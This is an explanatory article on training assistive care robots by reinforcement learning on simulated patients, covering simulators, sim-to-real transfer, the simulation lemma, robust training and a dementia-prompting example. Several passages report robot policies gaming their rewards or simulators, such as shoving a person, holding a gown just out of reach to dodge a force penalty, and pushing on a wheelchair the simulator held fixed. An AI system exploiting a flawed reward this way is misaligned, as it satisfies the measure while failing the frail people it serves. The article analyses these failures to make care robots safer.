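# Training care robots on simulated people: how well the learned behaviour transfers to real robots and real patients

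## Why care robots are trained on simulated people

Care robots help people with activities of daily living, which are self-care tasks such as eating, dressing, washing and moving from bed to chair. Some use an arm and a gripper, while others help mainly by talking. Researchers often train them by reinforcement learning, in which software improves through trial and error, and usually run the trials on a computer with a simulated person in place of the care recipient. The learned behaviour doesn't always work when a real robot helps a real person, who is often frail.

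In *Learning to Collaborate from Simulation for Robot-Assisted Dressing*, Clegg, Erickson and colleagues (2019) simulated a robot pulling the sleeve of a hospital gown onto the arm of someone with dyskinesia, a disorder that makes muscles move involuntarily. The person can't hold the arm still, and the sleeve blocks a camera's view of it once the cloth covers it.

The state is the whole situation at one instant: the person's pose, the robot's pose, and the shape of the cloth. The robot receives only an observation of the state, which here consists of its own joint angles and velocities, the force at its gripper, the positions of the person's joints, and readings from a proximity sensor that detects a body through fabric. An action is a small change in the robot's target joint angles. The policy is the learned rule that turns each observation into an action. Here it is a small neural network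 that runs a hundred times a second. After each action, the simulator computes the next state. Where chance plays a part, as it does with the involuntary movements, transition probabilities determine how likely each next state is, given the current state and action. Each state also has a reward, a number used as a proxy for good care.

Training starts from a network that acts more or less at random. The software tries the task, adjusts the network so that actions followed by high reward become more likely, and tries again. Formally, it searches for the network parameters that maximise the expected sum of rewards over an attempt, E[Σ r(s, a)]. The learned behaviour therefore depends on how the reward r is defined. When Clegg and colleagues first used a reward designed for people dressing themselves, with no term for force on the person, the robot learned to shove the person and to stretch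 the gown against the neck. When they trained from scratch with an added penalty on force, the robot learned to avoid the penalty by holding the gown just out of reach, so the person never got dressed. Starting with a mild penalty and increasing it later worked. For a simulated person with no impairment, this raised the share of attempts with peak force below 50 newtons (roughly the weight of five kilograms) from 9% to 95%.

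Based on the published training settings, the robot makes between 47,000 and 100,000 attempts at the sleeve, each lasting six seconds. The shoving occurs in some of the early attempts.

### Why real data are scarce

A robot learning from scratch makes many thousands of mistakes, and no ethics board would let it make them on patients. Even gentle, supervised data collection soon becomes difficult because participants get tired. In *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (Shankar, Ding and Gao, 2026), ten adults with paralysis watched videos of a kitchen robot and chose between pairs of behaviours. Full coverage needed 153 comparisons, but the participants managed about 41 before a 30-minute cut-off, even without a real robot in the room. Sessions are also hard to schedule because medical specialists often have to attend, as Xu (2025) notes in *Robot Learning with Sparsity and Scarcity*,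 a thesis on robots that include a powered hand brace for stroke survivors.

Getting people to the laboratory is also difficult. *Multiple Ways of Working with Users to Develop Physically Assistive Robots* (Nanavati, Pascher and colleagues, 2024) reports that nearly half of user studies of these robots include nobody with the disability the robot is meant to assist. A participant may have to book a caregiver and a vehicle, then rearrange meals and medicines around the visit. For people with profound motor deficits, *In-home and remote use of robotic body surrogates* (2018) describes many earlier studies with only one or a few participants. Some of this scarcity comes from how laboratories recruit. One of the teams in Nanavati and colleagues' paper rented a booth at a rehabilitation trade fair and ran sessions with 24 participants in four days. That is a good number for an evaluation, but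 it provides very little data for training a robot by trial and error.

Dementia also raises the question of consent. *Comparing in-person and remote consent of people with dementia* (Batool and colleagues, 2025) describes recruitment for an English trial of a dementia support worker. About one in ten of the people approached joined the study, and recruiting each one took 9 researcher-hours when meetings were in person and 14 when they were remote. Researchers had to judge each person's capacity to consent and, where it was lacking, turn to a consultee, someone who declares what the person would have wanted. The low recruitment rate had several causes, including unwillingness to take part, and letting a robot pull on one's arm is presumably a bigger step than accepting a support worker. Capacity can also be hard to assess because it comes and goes, and *Identifying Facilitators and Obstacles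 in Piloting Dementia Initiatives*, a systematic review, lists fluctuating cognition as an obstacle. However, *Informed consent in dementia research*, which draws on discussions with people affected by dementia, reports that misconceptions about what people with dementia can and want to do exclude some who are willing and able to consent.

Finally, data from one care recipient may not generalise well to another. The signals Xu recorded from stroke survivors varied between people and from day to day in the same person. In the sleeve task, a policy trained only on an unimpaired simulated person succeeded in 53% of attempts on simulated people with weak muscles and 57% on those with a restricted elbow. Surprisingly, involuntary movement caused it no difficulty. Researchers who want real data on such differences often rely on participants who imitate impairments. In *GRACE*, Liu, Ju and colleagues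 (2025) set out to predict how far people with limited mobility can move their arms. Their training data came from 11 participants aged 20 to 30, who wore resistance bands arranged with an occupational therapist's help to mimic stroke, spinal cord injury and other conditions.

A simulator avoids all of these limits. It can produce thousands of weak arms and stiff elbows without hurting anyone, but somebody has to decide how each one behaves.

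### Inside a care simulator

*Assistive Gym* (Erickson, Gangaram and colleagues, 2019) introduced an open-source simulator that later work has used repeatedly. It covers six tasks: scratching an itch, bathing in bed, feeding, giving a drink, dressing, and lifting an arm back onto the bed. The simulator is simple enough to examine one part at a time.

The simulator Assistive Gym models an average adult by default, either male or female, with 40 movable joints. The model's size, weight and joint limits match published 50th-percentile values, and users can change its body shape.

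The simulator also models how people move, including three impairments. For tremor, it takes the joint angle the person is aiming for, q, and alternates the actual target between q + ε and q − ε at each time step. The offset ε is drawn once per simulated person from between 0 and 20 degrees, so the shake is perfectly regular. Clegg and colleagues instead model involuntary movement as fresh random noise. For weakness, the simulator multiplies each joint's maximum strength by a random factor between 0.25 and 1, and for stiffness it multiplies the range of motion by a factor between 0.5 and 1. Each simulated person has only one of these impairments, whereas the stroke-like condition in Liu and colleagues restricts the shoulder, elbow and forearm together. A separate neural network, trained on motion-capture recordings, detects arm poses that no human could reach, and the simulator then returns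 the arm to the last pose that was possible.

Then the person has to respond to help in some way. Assistive Gym offers two options. In the first, the simulated person tries to hold still. In the second, the person has a policy too and learns alongside the robot, with both of them trained on the same reward. The choice matters enormously. These are success rates over 100 simulated trials, for whichever of the robots earned the highest reward on each task:

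| Task | Person holds still | Person learns to help |
|---|---|---|
| Itch scratching | 54% | 68% |
| Bed bathing | 24% | 81% |
| Feeding | 88% | 99% |
| Drinking | 72% | 79% |
| Dressing | 26% | 89% |
| Arm lifting | 8% | not tested |

An active person could often lift the arm unaided, so the last cell is empty. The right-hand column may be a poor guide to real patients, because it describes a partner who wants exactly what the robot's designers want and has practised with this one robot throughout training. Few care recipients are like that. Hinckeldey, Fosong and colleagues (2025) addressed this weakness in *Assistax*, using a newer simulator. They trained 630 simulated partners per task, with various impairments and preferences, and tested robots on partners that had not been used in the robots' training. Performance fell when these new partners had new combinations of preferences, but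 most of the loss disappeared when the training partners resembled the test partners.

A simulator's contact physics determines how gripper, cloth and skin interact, and making it more realistic takes more computing time. Training a policy in Assistive Gym took between 2 and 19 hours for tasks without cloth and about six days for dressing. Hinckeldey and colleagues made their simulator run up to 412 times faster than comparable older ones, partly by leaving out cloth and soft bodies. By contrast, in *A Physics-Consistent Benchmark for Contact-Rich Human-Robot Interaction in Assistive Care*, He, Yuan and colleagues (2026) gave their simulated person soft tissue over a skeleton and joints that give way when pushed. They calibrated the softness against measurements from a robot arm pressing on a care manikin, then tested existing controllers on touching, pushing and scrubbing. The best controller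 completed 102 of 140 trials, but only 79 without touching the wrong body region or using too much force. Tests on a simpler simulated body might not have revealed these failures.

The simulator must also model the robot and its sensors. Assistive Gym includes four commercial robots (PR2, Jaco, Baxter and Sawyer). Ten times per simulated second, an action changes the angles of the seven joints in a robot's arm. It is harder to decide what information the robot should receive. The exact position of every joint in the person's body is available in simulation, but a policy that relies on this information will fail without it. Erickson and colleagues therefore restrict the observation to what a real robot could plausibly obtain: its own joint positions, the position of its gripper or tool, the force there, and the locations of a few of the person's joints. They suggest that cameras or a pressure-sensing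 mat could locate the person's joints. However, these locations are exact in the simulator, and a camera cannot locate an elbow exactly when it is inside a sleeve.

Last, the reward. Assistive Gym adds two parts, r(s) = r_R(s) + r_H(s). The first measures success at the task, such as how far the sleeve has travelled up the arm. The second stands for the person's preferences:

r_H(s) = −Σ αᵢ ωᵢ Cᵢ(s)

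Each Cᵢ is a cost, αᵢ is 1 or 0 depending on whether that cost applies to the task, and ωᵢ is its weight. The seven costs are fast movement of the robot's hand, force applied away from the target, force above 10 newtons near the target, spilled food or water, food or water entering the mouth too fast, force from clothing, and high pressure from large tools. Spills have a weight of 1 and clothing force a weight of 0.01. Erickson and colleagues offer these as a common baseline for all six tasks. A "preference" here is therefore a designer's estimate of what people in general dislike, and a policy can satisfy it fully while still doing things that the person it is helping dislikes.

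Each policy trained on 50,000 attempts of 20 seconds each, equivalent to about 278 hours of continuous care. With 36 copies of the simulator running in parallel, training for the quickest task took two hours.

The later *RCareWorld* (Ye, Xu and colleagues, 2022) replaced the average adult with six avatars built from clinical data on particular care recipients. One has had a brainstem stroke, three have spinal cord injuries at different heights, one has cerebral palsy and one is paralysed on the left side. For each joint, the model distinguishes how far the person can move it alone from how far a caregiver can move it for them, which matters a good deal when putting an arm into a sleeve. The skeleton can have muscles that drive it or soft tissue that covers it, though soft tissue slowed the simulation from 507 frames a second to 87. The avatars live in 16 furnished houses with three levels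 of accessibility. The rewards are simpler than in Assistive Gym. For dressing, the robot's reward is only the negative of its distance to the target, with no term for force or comfort, so making the body more realistic does not by itself train the robot to handle it carefully.

*GenPHRI* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automates scene building. A user types a request such as scratching someone's right forearm, and AI models that handle both text and images generate a posed human body, place it on suitable furniture, position the robot and write the code for its motion. Other models critique each step, and a coordinating model can revise earlier steps, for example by moving the robot closer when it can't reach the arm. The system produced 50 scenes without manual work, after an average of 16 rounds of critique per scene. Its policies learn by imitating the generated motions, without trial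 and error or a reward. The simulated people in the training data are still about as simple as in earlier work. They don't move, and they have no soft tissue, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the amount of computing it would require.

### Help by touch and help by talking

All of these examples involve physical assistance, where the robot touches the body or something attached to it. In verbal assistance, the robot prompts, reminds or encourages, and the care recipient makes the movements. Ye and colleagues include a small example, a humanoid robot that demonstrates arm exercises and signals when the user is following correctly. They programmed that behaviour by hand, but a robot can also learn when to prompt and how much help to give.

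The simulation then needs almost no model of the person's body. It mainly has to represent their state of mind, such as whether they have understood, have forgotten the next step, or are getting upset. A physics engine can't compute how a confused person will respond to a second reminder, so the designer has to set the transition probabilities between these states, from data if there are any and otherwise from expert judgement. Most simulated people with dementia are built this way. A wrong guess about someone's patience is much harder to detect than an error in a physical simulator, which tends to show up as a wrong force or a missed contact that an instrument can measure.

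### From the simulator to the real robot

A policy usually performs differently outside even a good simulator, and the difference is called the sim-to-real gap. In zero-shot transfer, the trained policy runs on the real robot with no further training. Wang and colleagues tried this with 12 volunteers aged 18 to 35. On average, the robot wiped 80% of the targets on the back and legs, compared with 86% in simulation. When scratching a forearm, it reached 79% of the targets, compared with 92% in simulation, and this fell to 63% when the volunteers moved the arm partway through. The real trials were scored a little more strictly, since a simulated target counted as done when the tool came within two centimetres, while a real one required contact or removal. Even so, the gap was widest when the volunteers moved their arms, which the training data had not included.

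Fine-tuning means training the policy further on a small amount of data from real sessions. It can correct errors that nobody foresaw, but it brings back the difficulties of recruitment, fatigue and consent on a smaller scale.

Domain randomisation tries to prevent the problem by varying the simulator's settings during training, so that the policy learns to cope with many possible worlds, in the hope that the real one is among them. Assistive Gym does a version of this by drawing a random body, impairment and starting position for each attempt. The method protects only within the ranges the designer chose, so a policy trained on tremors of up to 20 degrees cannot be relied on to handle tremors of 30 degrees.

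A robot can also work without a reactive policy. In open-loop replay, it plays back a motion recorded in simulation and ignores whatever happens meanwhile, whereas closed-loop control keeps adjusting to new observations. Wang and colleagues tried a similar method to replay for the bathing task. The robot estimated the volunteer's body shape from a single photograph, fitted the generated motion to it and carried out that motion without further adjustment. It wiped 39% of the targets, half as many as the closed-loop policy, mainly because the estimate could put the body several centimetres too near or too far away. A successful replay is therefore some evidence about the motion, but very little about whether the robot could cope with a person who shifts in bed.

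Tests of these policies differ most in how close they come to the people the system is meant for. Tests run entirely in simulation are the furthest away, because they rely on the same assumptions as the training. Virtual reality tests replace the simulated reactions with those of real people, but usually no robot touches them. Tests on mannequins involve real cloth and real forces, but the body doesn't react. Testing on a single volunteer adds reactions, but only one person's. Trials with groups of healthy volunteers are closer still, though these people can hold still when asked, say that something hurts, and pull away. The closest trials involve people who have dementia, a stroke or a severe motor impairment, some of whom can't do any of those things.

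## Theory: how errors in a simulated person become errors in a policy

Tests in simulation can't measure how much a wrong assumption about people worsens a policy's performance with real people. Researchers can calculate part of this effect mathematically, because a simulated person is formally a set of transition probabilities that differ somewhat from the real ones.

Some differences between a simulator and the world don't affect how well a robot performs. *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, a survey by Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), distinguishes the mismatch between simulator and world from the change in performance it causes, which it calls the sim-to-real gap. A simulator can have the wrong wallpaper without affecting a robot that works by touch, but a small mistake about when a person pulls away could ruin a whole session.

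### Where the errors come from

Bias can enter a care simulator in at least seven places:

- Body size and posture. A policy trained on upright, average bodies has never had to bring a spoon to someone slumped sideways in a wheelchair. Even torso height matters, as a virtual-reality study described later found.
- Movement. A policy could learn to time its approach to the regular beat of Assistive Gym's tremor, whereas a real tremor comes and goes.
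- Response to the robot. Simulators usually give people fixed patterns of motion and a few basic reactions, as Aljalbout and colleagues note. If the simulated person never flinches, the policy has no reason to approach slowly.
- Contact and cloth physics. To save computing time, many simulators treat contact as a set of points or springs. Real skin deforms, and friction changes with speed, so a washcloth that glides in simulation may drag on a real back.
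- The robot's controller and sensors. Simulated motors usually produce the commanded force at once. Real ones lag, and the manufacturer's hidden filters can alter the command, so a robot may go on pressing briefly after the policy commands it to stop. Depth cameras also lose data at the edges of objects, while many simulators only add random noise of a constant size.
- The reward. Assistive Gym penalises force near the target only above 10 newtons, on healthy skin and on a pressure sore alike.
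- The people left out. Assistive Gym never trains a policy on someone with both a tremor and a stiff elbow.

### The simulation lemma

The simulation lemma is the standard result on how much such errors can worsen a policy's performance. Kearns and Singh (2002) proved the original version in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, while working out how often a learning program must try each action before its model of the world is good enough to use. Their version requires every transition probability in the model to be within a small margin of the true value, and the margin shrinks as the number of states grows.

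Later versions usually measure the error by total variation distance, which is the share of probability that the simulator assigns to the wrong next states. Suppose that after a second reminder a simulated person does the next step with probability 70%, waits with probability 20% and gets upset with probability 10%. If the real figures are 65%, 20% and 15%, the simulator has assigned 5% of the probability to doing the step when it belongs to getting upset, so the total variation error is 5%.

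The lemma also discounts future rewards, so a reward that arrives t steps from now is multiplied by γᵗ, where γ is a number below 1. The value of a policy is the expected total of these discounted rewards. If each reward lies between 0 and Rmax, no policy can have a value above Rmax(1 + γ + γ² + …), which equals Rmax/(1−γ). With γ = 0.95 and Rmax = 1, the maximum is 20.

Now take one fixed policy and run it in both worlds. Let V be its real value, V̂ its value in the simulator, and e the largest total variation error in any situation. Then:

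|V − V̂| ≤ γ e Rmax / (1−γ)²

The proof is short. The value of a state is the immediate reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state. The policy and the reward are the same in both worlds, so the immediate rewards cancel when one value is subtracted from the other. If P(s′) and P̂(s′) are the real and simulated probabilities of moving from s to s′ under the policy, this leaves:

V(s) − V̂(s) = γ Σ P(s′) [V(s′) − V̂(s′)] + γ Σ [P(s′) − P̂(s′)] V̂(s′)

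Let D be the largest difference between V and V̂ in any state. The sum containing V(s′) − V̂(s′) is an average of such differences, so it can't exceed D. The remaining sum is the effect of the misplaced probability. Since V̂ lies between 0 and Rmax/(1−γ), moving a share e of the probability from the worst next state to the best changes the expected value by at most e Rmax/(1−γ). Therefore D ≤ γD + γ e Rmax/(1−γ). Subtracting γD from both sides and dividing by 1−γ gives the lemma.

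With a discount factor of γ = 0.95, a 5% error gives a bound of 0.95 × 0.05 / 0.0025 = 19, out of a possible 20. A 1% error gives a bound of 3.8.

The factor 1/(1−γ) appears twice because a single wrong transition can affect everything that follows, and such an error can occur at every step. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that errors in the reward itself don't have this quadratic effect. A reward that is off by 0.01 at every step changes the value by at most 0.2. This is reassuring only when the reward error is small, which it is not if the designer leaves pain out of the reward altogether.

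### What a bound of 19 out of 20 means

A bound of 19 out of 20 rules out almost nothing, so this argument can't exclude the possibility that a 5% error will destroy a policy, but it also doesn't show that this will happen.

Part of the trouble is the argument. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, show that the usual proof counts a fresh 5% of misplaced probability at every step, so that after twenty steps it has misplaced all the probability there is, and it then carries on. They instead track how far the real and simulated futures still overlap, which is at least (1−e)ᵗ after t steps. If the reward is correct, the bound becomes:

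Rmax/(1−γ) − Rmax/(1−γ(1−e))

This comes to about 9.7 for a 5% error and 3.2 for a 1% error. Lobel and Parr construct a case that reaches this bound exactly, so it can't be tightened without further assumptions.

Their case also applies to care. If a simulated person always cooperates, earning the robot a reward of 1 at every step, the policy's value in simulation is 20. If the real person has a 5% chance at each step of refusing help for the rest of the session, the policy's real value is only 10.3. If a person who refuses instead cooperates again at the next step, the real value is 19.1, even though the simulator's error is still 5%. The size of the error is therefore a poor guide to the damage unless one also knows whether the person, and the session, can recover.

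A small bound would be reassuring, but calculating it requires knowing e. For the bound to be 1 out of 20 or less, e has to be below about 0.26%. Estimating the probability of even one fifty-fifty reaction with a standard error that small takes roughly 36,000 observations of the same kind of person in the same situation. The care studies described so far had a few dozen participants at most.

Total variation works well enough for a robot that prompts, where the next state might be "understood" or "upset". It works less well for a robot that dresses people, because it treats a sleeve that lands a millimetre from its predicted position as being in a different state, and the error can count as 100%. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (Dann, Mansour and Mohri, 2026) therefore also uses Wasserstein distance, which takes account of how far apart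 the predicted and actual states are. Its version of the simulation lemma averages the error over the situations that the policy reaches, so a simulator can model falls very badly and still be accurate for a policy that never causes one.

### Why training makes the errors worse

The simulation lemma compares a single policy's value in the simulator with its value in the real world. Training introduces a further bias because it searches a huge number of policies and keeps the one that scores best in the simulator.

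Suppose ten policies are all worth exactly 10 in reality, and the simulator independently overrates or underrates each by 1, with equal chances. The simulator is right on average, but the highest of the ten scores will be 11 unless the simulator underrates all ten, which happens about once in a thousand. Anyone who picks the policy with the highest score will therefore almost always overestimate it. *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning* (Muratore, Gienger and Peters, 2019) calls this the simulation optimisation bias, and shows that the expected value of the highest score is never below the true value of the best policy, even when the errors in the simulator's settings average out to zero.

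Policies exploit simulator errors more often than chance would predict, because reinforcement learning searches for high scores and an error is often the easiest way to get one. One policy, described in a later section, pushed on a wheelchair that its simulator had fixed in place. Dann and colleagues note that a simulator can be 99% accurate on average and still be wrong about one crucial transition that a policy learns to visit repeatedly. High average accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a care simulator is suitable for training. The same paper treats exploiting a flawed reward as the same mathematical problem. For example, a robot that Clegg and colleagues trained to avoid force did so by holding the gown just out of reach.

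Lobel and Parr explain that a policy trained in the simulator can fall short of the best real policy by up to twice the simulation lemma's bound, because the simulator may overestimate the value of the chosen policy and underestimate the value of the best one. For the 1% error above, the maximum shortfall is about 6.4 out of 20.

Real data only partly solve the problem. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* gives a second version of the lemma, in which the error has two parts: the model's inaccuracy on the data, and the distance between the new policy and the behaviour that produced the data. Recordings of nurses show how patients respond to nurses, so if a robot discovers a technique no nurse would use, the recordings don't show how a patient would respond to it.

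Dann and colleagues propose building the simulator on the assumption that policies will exploit its errors. They train an adversary, a policy that looks for the largest difference between simulated and real value, then collect real data where it finds one and correct the model. On simulated control tasks, this cut prediction error in the important regions by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2. The method is a good idea for a robot that can fail safely, but with a frail person, the situations the adversary selects are likely to be ones where nobody should collect data.

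### Training for many possible people

Domain randomisation and robust Markov decision processes both replace the single simulated person with a range of them. The goal of domain randomisation is to find the policy with the highest average value over that range. A Markov decision process consists of states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) defines the goal of the robust version as finding the policy with the highest worst-case value over a set of possible transition probabilities, called the uncertainty set.

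If the real person's transition probabilities are in the set, the robust policy will do at least as well on average with that person as its worst-case value. The difficulty is computing that value. Grand-Clément (2026) explains in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* that efficient methods depend on an assumption called rectangularity, under which the worst case in one state places no restriction on the worst case in another. This is quite pessimistic for a care recipient, because the calculation may combine the weakest arm in one position with the most violent pull in the next, although no actual person has both.

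Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021) proved in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* that a policy trained by domain randomisation on M candidate worlds loses at most on the order of D√(M³ H log(MH)) compared with the best policy for the real world. Here H is the number of steps, and D now stands for a limit on the expected number of steps needed to get from any state to any other. Ignoring the logarithm, a session a hundred times longer raises the bound on the total loss only tenfold, so the bound on the loss per step shrinks. The policy achieves this by using its memory of the early steps, from which it can identify which world it is in and then act accordingly.

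Three conditions matter here: the real world has to be among the candidates, training has to find the best policy for the average, and the robot must always be able to get back to any earlier state. Chen and colleagues show that without the last condition, the loss can grow in proportion to the length of the session, the worst possible rate. Robot arms can usually return to where they started, but a care recipient with torn skin can't, and one who has lost trust in the robot may not. A care robot should therefore rely as little as possible on trial and error to find out what kind of person it is dealing with.

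The guarantee is also weaker for patients whom few simulated people resemble. When the range is continuous, the main term of Chen and colleagues' bound is divided by the probability that randomisation draws a world close to the real one. If 10% of the simulated people resemble one patient and 1% resemble another, the second patient's bound is about ten times looser, other things being equal. If none of them resemble a patient, the bound gives no guarantee for that patient.

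Like domain randomisation, robust training doesn't cover a person outside the chosen range. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) notes that the designer has to fix the range in advance, which presumes some knowledge of how the real world will differ from the simulation. *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (2025) describes what happens to a walking robot when that knowledge is wrong. A robot trained only with masses that are too high may hold its body so high that it tips over, while one trained only with masses that are too low crouches too close to the ground. The problem doesn't show up in the simulation scores, because the policy walks well under the wrong masses.

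Widening the range of the simulated person's parameters helps with errors of degree, such as a real elbow that is stiffer than the simulated one, but not with kinds of behaviour that the simulator doesn't contain. For example, varying tremor from 0 to 90 degrees never produces a person who grabs the robot's wrist.

Averages can also hide harm to some of the simulated people within the range. Suppose a designer limits the average harm score to 1, and a policy scores 0 with nine simulated people and 8 with the tenth. The policy passes with an average of 0.8. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) shows that ordinary domain randomisation can underestimate real-world harm, partly because of such averaging. Its method runs several randomised simulators and adds a penalty wherever their predictions of what happens next differ. The method stayed within its safety limits on two real robots, and it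 is proven safe if the penalty is at least as large as the effect of the true mismatch between simulation and reality. That condition is hard to check for people. If every simulated person lacks a reaction that real people have, the simulators' predictions will match and the penalty will be close to zero.

### What caution costs

A robot trained to handle everyone usually does less well with the typical person. Engineers call this loss the price of robustness, which *On Computing and Pricing of Adjustable Robust Chemical Process Designs* (2025) defines as the performance a cautious design gives up in the expected scenario. As and colleagues acknowledge that their penalty can keep a robot away from safe regions. In care, the likely result is a gentle robot that doesn't finish the job, for example leaving the person half dressed.

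Robust policies vary a good deal in how much performance they give up in the expected scenario. In the control problem studied in *Optimality of Linear Policies in Distributionally Robust Linear Quadratic Control* (2025), the robust policy greatly reduced worst-case cost and barely raised cost in the expected scenario. This result may not carry over to dressing someone, which lacks that problem's very regular mathematical structure.

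The choice of objective matters too. These values are invented, for a population in which nine people in ten are typical and one is frail:

| Policy | Typical person | Frail person | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm | 18 | 4 | 16.6 | 4 |
| Gentle | 10 | 9 | 9.9 | 9 |
| Moderate | 15 | 8 | 14.3 | 8 |

Domain randomisation selects the firm policy, which serves the frail person badly. Robust training selects the gentle policy, which scores 1 point higher than the moderate policy with the frail person but 5 points lower with the typical person. Neither method selects the moderate policy, although it scores within 3 points of the best available policy for each person. *Flexible Near Optimal Policies under Model Uncertainty* (2026) addresses this weakness by limiting the loss in each model separately. This seems the better aim for care, since each patient has an interest in how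 the robot treats them, not in its average performance.

The easiest way to reduce the drawbacks of randomisation is to measure more first. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) warns that "Broader is not always better", and recommends identifying the important dynamics, then varying only what remains uncertain, within plausible ranges and with plausible links between the settings. Developers of a care simulator could measure one patient's range of motion and randomise around it, though patience and trust are much harder to measure.

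### When the person adapts to the robot

All of these results assume that the person is part of an environment with fixed transition probabilities, where the chances of what comes next depend only on the current state and action. But someone's reaction to a tenth reminder depends on the previous nine, and on what they have come to expect of the robot.

*Exploration and Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (2026), which is not about care robots, divides the error caused by an inaccurate simulator into two parts. Response error arises when the real person reacts differently from the simulated one in the same state. State-displacement error arises because, after a few such reactions, the real person is no longer in the state the simulator predicts. If reminders annoy people slightly more than the designer assumed, each reminder works slightly less well than predicted, and the robot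 also encounters annoyed people more often than it did in training.

A designer can add trust, fatigue and expectations to the state. The robot can't observe these directly, so it has to infer them from behaviour. Somebody also still has to supply their transition probabilities.

People adapt to the robot, which causes a further problem that more data may not fix. Suppose caregivers wait half a minute before helping a person with a shirt button, and the person fastens it alone in six tries out of ten. A designer builds a simulator from these sessions and rewards the robot for finishing quickly, so the policy learns to step in after five seconds. The person comes to expect this and tries less, and unaided success falls to two in ten. Fine-tuning the simulator on the new sessions would then make immediate help look even more justified. The retrained simulator could be accurate about the person's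 current behaviour even though the robot has made them more dependent.

The simulation lemma still applies to any one policy, if P describes how the person behaves once they are used to that policy. But the error e is then different for every policy, and data gathered under an old policy may be of little use for evaluating a new one. Robust training could in principle include every way a person might adapt. Grand-Clément shows that robust Markov decision processes are equivalent to a kind of two-player game in which the opponent picks the transition probabilities that hurt the robot most, so this approach would treat the care recipient as an adversary. At the other extreme, the partner in Assistive Gym learns alongside the robot and shares its reward. Someone who wants the shirt on but dislikes how the robot puts it on falls between these extremes, and the designer has to decide where, usually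 from very little evidence.

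## Studies with no patient: simulated people with dementia

Several research groups have trained a robot on a simulated person with dementia. The researchers decided how the simulated person reacts to each kind of prompt, and no patients took part.

*Integrating Reinforcement Learning and AI Agents for Adaptive Robotic Interaction and Assistance* (Yuan, Hasnaeen and colleagues, 2025) gives enough detail for a reader to check the robot's decisions by hand. The software, meant for humanoid robots such as Pepper, helps someone with mild or moderate dementia through a shopping exercise. The person picks three items from a list, then chooses the right cash to pay for them.

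### The simulated shopper

At each step, the shopper can have any combination of four difficulties (forgetfulness, confusion, anger and disengagement), which gives 2⁴ = 16 possible states. The exercise is divided into small subtasks, such as identifying the first item, and the shopper completes a subtask as soon as all four difficulties are absent. The model therefore cannot represent someone who is calm and confident but picks up the wrong tin. After five unsuccessful tries, the robot skips to the next subtask.

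The robot has four levels of help, adapted from a test that occupational therapists use to assess self-care. It can do nothing, encourage the person ("Keep at it"), give a hint, often as a question ("Is there anything missing?"), or give a direct instruction ("Check the recipe again"). The designers' transition table sets the chance that a difficulty continues to the next step. These are the figures when it is the only difficulty present, with the reward penalty for each kind of help in the last row:

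| | No help | Encouragement | Hint | Instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgetfulness continues | 99% | 99% | 40% | 5% |
| Confusion continues | 99% | 99% | 60% | 5% |
| Anger continues | 100% | 5% | 100% | 100% |
| Disengagement continues | 99% | 5% | 99% | 99% |
| Penalty on completing the subtask | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 |

A shopper with no difficulties and no help has a 30% chance of becoming forgetful at the next step, 30% of becoming confused, 20% of becoming disengaged and 5% of becoming angry. Existing difficulties raise these chances. Disengagement, for example, adds 20 percentage points to the chance of anger. Hints and instructions prevent all new forgetfulness and confusion, and encouragement prevents all new anger and disengagement.

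Yuan and colleagues based these figures on their own assumptions and on qualitative observations from earlier studies, not on measured frequencies. They acknowledge that the model covers a general case and ignores the variety among people with dementia.

Some of the simulation's figures largely determine what the robot will learn. A simulated shopper who is angry stays angry unless the robot offers encouragement or skips the subtask, and encouragement works 95% of the time. Any competent learning method will therefore find that the robot should encourage angry people. The trained robot does so, but this isn't evidence that encouragement calms real people.

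The robot receives 50 points for completing a subtask and 20 for completing a task. It loses 1 point for every try and 1 for every time step. It also loses 1 point each for forgetfulness, confusion and disengagement for as long as they last, 5 for anger, and 10 for skipping a subtask. The completion penalties in the table are meant to make the robot give the least help that works, so that the person stays engaged and independent. But these penalties are small. The penalty for an instruction is only 2 points more than for a hint, on a subtask worth 50.

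### Training the robot and testing it

The robot learns by Q-learning, which keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total discounted reward that will follow from taking action a in state s. With 16 states and four actions, there are 64 estimates. After each step, the software adjusts the relevant one:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + 0.05 [r + 0.95 max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The first two terms in the bracket are the reward just received and the discounted value of the best action in the next state, s′. If they add up to more than the old estimate, the estimate rises by a twentieth of the difference. In one version of the training, the robot takes a random action a tenth of the time so that it keeps trying alternatives. In another, random actions are common at first and become rare. Training ran for 6,000 rounds of 30 shopping exercises, or 180,000 in all.

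Both versions reached a return (the total reward for an exercise) of about 140, compared with about 70 for a robot that chose its actions at random. Random choice is a weak comparison because it means doing nothing a quarter of the time, and the shopper's forgetfulness or confusion almost never clears without help. Yuan and colleagues didn't compare the robot with one following a simple rule, such as encouraging angry shoppers and instructing everyone else. They note that a higher return doesn't necessarily mean better care.

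The best policy gives a hint even to a shopper who has no difficulties. Over 1,000 simulated exercises, it had an average return of 144.3, compared with 139.2 for a policy that gives an instruction in that situation and 133.5 for one that gives encouragement. The hint helps because, in the transition table, it raises the shopper's chance of staying free of all four difficulties from 37% without help (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.95 × 0.8) to 76% (0.95 × 0.8). The simulation doesn't account for the possibility that a real person who is managing well might find constant hints irritating or come to depend on them.

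GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, turns these abstract states into a conversation. It writes what the shopper does and says, based on the shopper's current state, the task, the conversation so far and a description of an older adult with moderate dementia. Another copy of GPT-4o reads the shopper's actions and words and infers which of the four difficulties are present. The policy then chooses a level of help, and GPT-4o puts it into words.

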